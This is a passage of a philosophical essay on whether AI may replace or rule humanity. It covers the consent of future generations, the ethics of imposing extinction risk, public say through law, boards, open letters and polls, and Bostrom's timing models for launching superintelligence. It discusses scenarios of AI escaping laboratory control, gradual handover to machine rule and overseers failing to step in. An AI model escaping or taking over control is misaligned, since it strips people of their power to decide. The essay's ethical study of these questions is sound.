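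Every generation does some things that nobody can undo. People have drained marshes, founded cities and killed every great auk without asking their descendants. Paine's principle is more plausible as a claim about the power to decide than as a requirement to leave every option open, which nobody could meet. People don't choose the world they are born into, but they can change some of it if they keep the power to decide.

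Thomas Jefferson wanted the law to prevent one generation from binding the next. Using mortality tables, he calculated in 1789 that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in just under 19 years, and he proposed that laws should lapse after 19. James Madison objected that this would make government and property insecure. An expiry date might be worth that trouble for a handover to AI, but it would be useless if people had by then forgotten how to manage without AI.

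Future people can't defend such a safeguard. In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) observed that representative government responds only to present interests, and that by the time the unborn can complain, the culprits will be gone.

### People who would not otherwise exist

A defender of the handover might use the non-identity problem to argue that later generations have no grounds for complaint. Suppose AI takes over government in 2050, and people in 2200 live comfortably but have no say in government. They would owe their existence to the handover, just as the people in the coal example owe theirs to the coal policy.

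A case the philosopher Gregory Kavka invented in 1982 suggests a reply. A couple who had not planned to have children accept $50,000 to have a child who will be a rich man's slave. The child's life is worth living, and he would not exist without the deal. Most people still think the couple and the owner wrong him, because he has a right not to be a slave, however he came to exist. Someone in 2200 could likewise be glad to be alive and still object that people in 2050 had traded away her say in the matter.

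One could also hold that people must not make the future worse than it would be on its existing course, but need not make it better. Shiller replies that there may be no such course when the future depends so heavily on what people choose. Kavka's case avoids this problem because the child's complaint doesn't depend on any comparison.

But it covers only people who will exist. If humanity dies out, the people who might have come later are never born, so they have no rights to violate. It would then be wrong to bring people into a world where they had no say, but preventing them from existing would not wrong them.

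### Whether a voluntary end would wrong anyone

Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She relies on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. A person may reject a principle only because of how it would affect individuals.

She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

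1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
4. Existing people would suffer psychological trauma.

She accepts only the last two. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject a principle, and the end of civilisation matters only for its effects on people. If extinction imposed no unwanted harm on anyone alive, it would not be wrong. Killing everyone painlessly in their sleep would still be wrong, because they would not have agreed to die.

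If most people, but not all, chose to die out, the others might suffer a good deal. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people would lose confidence in much of what they do, such as searching for a cure for cancer, if they knew that nobody would live after them. The last generation would also need care in old age. But a lonely dissenter could not reasonably demand that other people have children for her sake, so her complaint supports a claim to care and company more than a veto.

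One could dispute Finneron-Burns's first exclusion. Derek Parfit argued that causing someone to exist can be good for that person, even though never existing would not have been bad for them. If he is right, possible people may have a claim to exist. But then every couple would face such claims from countless children they could have had, and could satisfy very few of them.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view of humanity choosing to end. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. But he thought individuals could remain celibate, because there was no danger of too few births. In his view, one person's freedom to have no children depends on enough others wanting them. If nobody did, a strict utilitarian might have to support forcing some people to have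 children, which many would find worse than letting humanity end.

Opponents of replacement also cannot rely on Sidgwick. He based his verdict on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. If machines could be happier still, his theory would give people a reason to make them.

### Duties that agreement could not cancel

Jonas held that people must act in a way compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He meant this as a rule for public policy, so a childless couple does not violate it. He thought the rule could not be derived from Immanuel Kant's ethics, because Kant asked whether everybody could act on the same principle without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity ending.

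Jonas argued that duties cannot exist without somebody to have them, so people must first ensure that beings capable of having duties go on existing, even if unhappiness continued to outweigh happiness. Unanimous consent would not remove this duty. People can release one another from duties they owe each other, but they do not owe this one to anybody alive.

It is much harder to say why the duty exists. If nobody is left, no duty goes unfulfilled, so the need for someone to have duties does not by itself show that there must always be someone. Jonas thought only metaphysics could provide the foundation, and he admitted he got "stuck" there, because modern science had undermined the idea of objective norms.

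Jonas's reason would not clearly exclude AI successors either, since machines capable of moral responsibility could have duties too. The phrase "genuine human life" does exclude them, but that restriction needs a separate defence. Jonas also asked who would choose the design for future human beings, by what standards and with what knowledge. Anyone proposing machine successors would have to answer the same questions.

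Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a less metaphysical reason. He contrasts the aim of maximising the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. If only the number of happy lives mattered, it would make no difference whether many trillions of people lived at once and then died out or lived over a much longer period. Frick thinks cherishing something does not commit a person to wanting more of it.

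Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's view might permit extinction. One can cherish the Great Sphinx without building another, but people die, so humanity is more like a forest, which disappears if nobody replaces the trees. She reports that Frick does not intend to permit extinction. He could say that people have reason to keep humanity going but no reason to make it as large as possible, though it is unclear how many people that would take.

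He does not think survival alone is enough. He imagines generations that each start from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by humanity is lost. AI could do something similar without killing anyone if it cut people off from their history.

People can lose something of final value without wronging anyone. Parents on the Isle of Man who raised their children in English wronged nobody, but something valuable was lost when Ned Maddrell, the last native speaker of Manx, died in 1974. Enthusiasts have since revived the language, partly from recordings, but after human extinction no people would be left to attempt a revival. So Frick's reason for preserving humanity is compatible with Finneron-Burns's conclusion about a voluntary end. Everybody could have a good reason not to let humanity die out, even if nobody had a right to stop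 them.

### Imposing a risk

Most AI developers are not trying to end humanity, but they might impose a risk of it. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million, although each person faces only a 1% risk. Now compare a project that is certain to kill 82 million people chosen at random:

| | 1% chance that everyone dies | 82 million deaths for certain |
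|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 82 million | 82 million |
| Chance that somebody dies | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that humanity ends | 1% | 0% |

One way to assess the projects is by each person's prospects before anybody knows the result. The two projects then look the same, and either would be acceptable if it offered everyone a large enough benefit. Another way is by the possible outcomes and what the victims could say in each. The first project will probably leave no victims, but if it fails, everyone is a victim and humanity ends. The second is certain to leave 82 million victims, each of whom would lose a whole life rather than 1% of one.

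Judging only by prospects seems too permissive, because it could allow a lottery that killed 82 million people. Judging only by outcomes can be too strict. If people drive, some pedestrian will certainly die, and his loss is far greater than any one driver's gain in convenience, but few people think all driving is wrong.

Safety regulators use both methods. In guidance from 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industry should not expose members of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. It also suggests that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. A 1% risk of killing everybody within a year would be 100 times the first limit and 50 times the second, which was meant for accidents far smaller than extinction.

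### Whether expected benefits can justify the risk

Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and the project would give her ten more if it succeeded. The 1% risk of death lowers her life expectancy by 0.4 years, and the 99% chance of ten more years raises it by 9.9, so she gains 9.5 years on average. Nearly everyone's life expectancy would improve in the same way.

That would not normally entitle anyone to proceed without asking her. A doctor may not force a treatment with those odds on a competent patient. She might also care more about having great-grandchildren than about living ten years longer, and then the project could make her prospects worse by her own standards.

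People accept some risks without being asked individually, such as those from traffic. Nearly everyone benefits from roads, the law limits the danger, and victims or their families can often claim compensation. But road crashes kill about one person in 7,000 each year, so a 1% risk of extinction would expose each person to roughly 70 years of average road risk at once. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation either.

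Developers could in theory pay people in advance for accepting the risk. American regulators value small reductions in risk at more than $10 million for each death prevented. Even at $10 million, compensating people for a 1% risk of death would cost $100,000 per person, or $820 trillion for the whole world, which is about seven years of global output. People in poorer countries might accept less than this American figure implies, and some people would not accept any sum.

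If benefits alone could justify the risk, they could justify almost any risk, as in the bet on machine consciousness. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about unrepresentative values also applies here, because the result depends on who decides how good success would be.

Jonas later took the opposite extreme. Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes his rule that the existence or essence of humanity must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action". Taken literally, the rule might be impossible to obey, because refusing to build AI could also be dangerous. Suppose humanity has a 3% chance of dying out in a pandemic this century, and AI would cut that to 1% while adding a 1% risk of its own. The total risk with AI would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%, which is lower than the 3% risk without it.

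The rule is more reasonable if it forbids people to risk humanity's existence to make life better, but allows them to accept a smaller danger in place of a larger one. The Claremont Review of Books describes Jonas's target as unlimited trust in technological progress, which fits this reading. A democratic decision might then authorise a small risk from AI, given good evidence that it would prevent a bigger one. I doubt that any vote could authorise a 1% chance of killing everyone for faster growth, because dissenters could not opt out of that risk, though they might be able to opt out of living under machines.

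People could also wait until the risk was lower. If ten years of safety research cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of deaths would fall by about 74 million. But roughly 620 million people die in ten years, so if AI would have prevented more than about 12% of those deaths, waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

That calculation leaves out everyone who might live later. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, and that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them. Someone who gives that difference great weight could favour a much longer delay. A woman with an incurable illness might agree about all the probabilities and still prefer to gamble now.

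## What say people have now

Nobody has held a vote on whether AI may replace humanity. People have some influence over AI through governments, the companies that build it and public pressure. Depending on the channel, they may have notice, which means they learn what a developer is doing; a voice, which means they can object, though the developer may go ahead anyway; or a veto, which means they can stop the developer. Valid consent requires the ability to refuse, so notice and a voice are enough only if somebody with a veto takes people's objections into account.

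### What governments can stop

The European Union has some of the strongest powers over AI now in force. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including the risk that people lose control of a model. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to withdraw the model from the European market.

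The European regulator can withdraw a system from sale in Europe, but it has no veto over building one. A company in California could train a superintelligence and use it only in its own laboratory, for example to design a better one. If the system escaped control there, Europeans would face the consequences, and their regulator could not have prevented this by withdrawing the system because it was never on sale.

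American state laws mostly require AI developers to disclose information. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who reveal dangers. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. California's law doesn't require a licence to train a model, so a company that published a plan and followed it could, without breaking that law, build a system it expected to replace people.

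On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The same month, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks. As of early October 2026, neither agreement required anyone to stop building any AI system.

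These two governments nevertheless have the most important unused veto, because most of the leading laboratories operate under their laws. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes how they might use it. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Citizens of other countries would benefit from the halt but would have no vote on whether to begin or end it.

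### Charters and boards

A company can always decline to release its own model, and some developers have set up structures meant to make that more likely. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 so that a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of its commercial arm, and a safety committee can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers. The public does not elect any of these bodies, and each could stop only its own company's system.

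OpenAI's history suggests that a board's veto can be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to "elect representatives to a new governance board". He said that if he weren't involved himself, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig points out that OpenAI never created such a board, and that its directors include the heads of a question-and-answer website and a large charity, a retired general and a former president of Sony. It concludes that Altman was lying, but OpenAI's failure to create the board doesn't prove that, since he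 may have meant the plan at the time.

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue that no board of directors could adequately represent everyone whose life AGI would change. They welcome experiments in which companies ask the public how a model should behave, but distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that invites input still decides which questions to ask. It might consult thousands of people on how a chatbot should discuss religion without asking whether to build the chatbot's successor. Lazar and Pascal want people to decide democratically whether to pursue AGI at all, and they propose a publicly funded developer to work alongside the private ones.

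### Open letters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation and think tank, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". In an early count, the Center for AI Safety found over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right.

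The demand for public buy-in is unusual because it treats public agreement as a separate requirement from safety. Even if every expert considered a system safe, the signatories would want the ban to remain until the public approved. But the statement doesn't define "strong" support or specify whether one country's public could approve on behalf of the rest. It has no legal force, so for now it only expresses its signatories' views.

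In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, people inside the AI industry ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The day after publication, the letter had 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

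The signatories turned to the government because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, every laboratory thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slower race. Each still has a reason to continue whatever the other does, because continuing can give it an advantage if the other slows and keeps it from falling behind if the other doesn't. They therefore end up in a faster race than either wanted. A rule binding both would give them the slower race they prefer.

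The letter calls for a way to slow AI down if necessary, but not for an immediate slowdown or for the public to decide when one is needed. Its signatories could also do more than sign a petition. Laboratories still need their researchers, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that a credible threat to leave can reverse a board's decision within days. If enough researchers refused to work on a system they expected to replace people, they could stop it or at least delay it for a long time. But they would be acting on their own judgment, and they too are unelected.

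### What polls have asked

Several recent US polls ask about advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) interviewed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. A July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans about the morality of creating AI.

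| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
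| Bryson Gillette | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% never or only once it is safe and controllable, including 30% never |
| Bryson Gillette | Is possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI? | 66% good reason, 23% bad reason |
| Bryson Gillette | Is the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to? | 65% good reason |
| Jain | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
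| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Would it be wrong to create AI, whatever the benefits? | 49.5% disagree |

Most of these questions concern regulation, and the answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The same temporary ban gets 63% support when the alternative is no regulation, but 21% when the alternative is mandatory standards. This is consistent with the 82% who want proof of control, because those standards would have required companies to prevent AI from evading human control. Most voters seem to want developers to meet conditions before building more powerful systems, and relatively few prefer an outright ban when such conditions are an option.

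The Wisconsin question is about AI in general, which includes translation software and medical scanners. Someone can think it morally fine to create AI and still oppose superintelligence, so this result doesn't contradict the others.

Bryson Gillette's questions come closest to the subject of replacement, because interviewers first described superhuman AI as better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. About two-thirds of respondents counted extinction and the loss of human decision-making as good reasons not to develop it. But 58% counted an end to disease, ageing and death as a good reason to develop it, and the answers don't show how people would weigh these risks against that benefit. Between 22% and 24% called each of the listed risks a bad reason not to develop it. Some of them may have thought the risks unlikely, and others may have misread the scale.

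Respondents who knew more about what current AI can do were more worried. Of those who scored high on a test of this knowledge, 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. However, 52% of people with jobs in AI supported unrestricted development.

In none of these polls did pollsters ask what risk of extinction would be acceptable or whether AI should succeed humans. The 64% figure combines people who never wanted superhuman AI with people who wanted it only once it was safe. The first group would presumably refuse to be governed by a machine, however kind it was. The second might accept such a government after sufficient proof of safety, or might want a safe AI only as a tool. To learn what people think about replacement, pollsters would have to tell them to assume that the AI was safe and benevolent, then ask whether it should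 have the final say.

Answers about jobs are an even poorer guide to whether people would accept machine rule. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people may avoid thinking about death, or may struggle to see how extinction relates to their own lives. A campaign that won support by talking about unemployment would have a mandate to protect jobs, but it could not claim that its supporters had also rejected machine rule. Some of them might welcome machine rule if it came with a good income.

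In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two. Jain concludes in the title that these voters don't care. They might doubt that voting makes a difference, or have more urgent worries, such as paying the rent. Either way, politicians risk few votes by ignoring these voters' fears about AI.

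The respondents were also all American. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even if every American gave the same answer, most of the people superintelligence would affect would still have no say.

### The complaint against the developers

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, says that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley, in Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, quotes him as adding that the leaders of the top laboratories believe there is a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and are willing to take that risk. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a milder version of the complaint at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, saying that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires".

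Harris's figure oversimplifies what AI leaders have said. Musk has given a 20% chance of annihilation, but others have given different numbers or none. Truthdig says Amodei puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25%, but he gave that number in a 2025 interview for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that people survive. Truthdig also quotes Altman as saying that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, a 2015 remark that he followed with a joke that there would be great companies in the meantime.

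The complaint doesn't depend on the exact probability of catastrophe. Truthdig describes a hypothetical fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. Nobody would let the company proceed just because the chance was 5% rather than 25%, or because it had promised cheaper food. The AI developers' position is odd because they have said publicly that their work could be catastrophic, yet have continued it without anything like the permission that regulators would demand of a chemical plant.

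Investors, chip makers, governments and thousands of employees could each slow AI development, and customers pay for part of it. But spreading influence among more people with a stake in AI is not the same as giving the public a say. And if each group leaves it to another to object, development may continue without any of them having approved the outcome.

Sidley wants a referendum but admits he has no idea what the ballot paper would say. The wording matters a lot, because polls that offer a choice between a ban and no rules get very different results from those that offer a ban or strict standards.

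### Staff who expect AI to rule

Some of the people building AI don't expect humans to keep the power to decide. Teslo describes a conversation in late 2026 with a man working at one of the large AI laboratories. He told her permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that once superintelligence arrived, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". He said nobody could stop superintelligence now, and that being ruled by it was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone would die.

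Teslo's evidence is one unnamed man and her impression that his view is not unusual. It doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree, and Amodei has publicly rejected such a handover. Teslo herself warns that being close to a technology doesn't make people good at predicting its effects on society.

Even so, the man's reasoning leaves no place for consent. He thinks the only choice left is between a kind machine ruler and extinction, and he doesn't claim that people have agreed to machine rule or that they would. If he is right that nobody can stop superintelligence, asking the public would be pointless. But he is helping to build it, and more than 1,200 employees of companies like his have said that governments should develop the means to slow it down.

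Many members of the public seem similarly resigned. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 64% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, or only once it was safe, but 67% expected somebody to develop it and only 23% expected technical limits or government to prevent it. People who expect to lose have less reason to campaign, and developers could then mistake their silence for approval.

Others favour a handover. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once "we" had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. If "we" means a laboratory's safety team, a few hundred people would be giving away everyone's authority. For "we" to mean humanity, the plan would need a way for people to judge for themselves whether the AI is aligned, and to refuse if they aren't satisfied. Teslo finds it hard to see where most of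 humanity would get to consent.

Lazar and Pascal think a handover could also happen without anyone planning it, as in the gradual scenarios described earlier. They doubt human supervisors would prevent this, because experience with automation suggests that people overseeing machines fail to step in when it matters.

### Whether government inaction is permission

Developers can reply that they build products within the law and don't govern anybody. They can also argue that the public already has a veto and has chosen not to use it, because elected governments could forbid superintelligence at any time, and voters would elect people to do so if they cared enough.

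This is a good answer to the charge that companies are tyrants, since legislatures have authority over them. People in a free society also don't normally need permission to do what the law allows. But a project can be legal because a legislature didn't act, without the public having agreed to its aims. Parliaments that did nothing about social media for years had not voted for its effects on teenagers. Citizens of countries without a leading laboratory can't use this veto at all.

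Governments also don't reliably do what voters say they want. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The accord that Trump signed three months later was voluntary. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, although proposals to do so keep returning in Washington. Voters are partly responsible for this gap, since few of them make AI a priority at elections, but the absence of a law still doesn't show that the public approves.

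### Technologies nobody voted on

As with AI, nobody held a referendum on the printing press, electricity or the internet, and all three changed the lives of people who hadn't asked for them. If progress had required everyone's permission, humanity would probably be much poorer.

People could respond to most earlier technologies after they had spread. Cars were in wide use before there were driving tests, seat belts or drink-driving laws, which voters obtained once they saw the harm. Sidley thinks AI already makes this harder, because if a chatbot nudges millions of people towards an opinion, nobody can easily trace the cause. Replacement would make it impossible, since people who had lost control to machines could not regulate them. The usual practice of allowing a technology first and correcting it later is therefore a poor precedent for AI that might take away that control.

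Lazar and Pascal give human cloning as an example of a technology that societies have held back. Many countries ban it, and as far as anyone knows nobody has cloned a human being. The example shows that people don't inevitably develop every technology they can. But cloning people promised little profit and no military advantage, so it doesn't show that governments can restrain a technology as valuable as AI.

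### Whether delay costs too many lives

Bostrom argues that people would also die if superintelligence were delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette.

His simplest model considers only people now alive. They have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases average life expectancy when

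(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Most of that result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Waiting can also make the launch safer, so Bostrom works out how long to wait. Suppose 2.5% of people die each year, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would have survived an immediate launch. People should therefore wait a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and not wait at all if it starts at 5%.

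Bostrom usually recommends longer delays when he assumes that people care less about the distant future, or that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already has centuries. He also thinks research would progress fastest once developers could study the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before releasing it fully.

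Bostrom lists many ways in which a longer pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Enforcing the pause might require a dangerously powerful state, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. These risks are serious reasons to design a pause well, but they don't show that the choice belongs to the developers.

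Bostrom's models leave out two things that matter for replacement. The first is future generations, which he deliberately sets aside, so the end of humanity counts for no more than the deaths of everyone now alive. The second is human control, which matters in the models only if it affects how long or how well people live. If machines ruled everyone permanently and kept them healthy for 1,400 years, that would count as a success unless losing control made people's lives much worse.

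His conclusions also differ from person to person. He concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A woman of 85 with a failing heart and a healthy man of 20 could accept the same estimates and reasonably disagree by decades about when it should arrive. Averaging over the whole population doesn't give either of them a reason why the other's preference should prevail.

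The comparison with surgery helps Bostrom's critics, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He sees a case for acceleration in Bostrom's paper and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reckoning, a man his age has more reason than most to want an early launch, but he would still be entitled to refuse if it were an operation on him alone.
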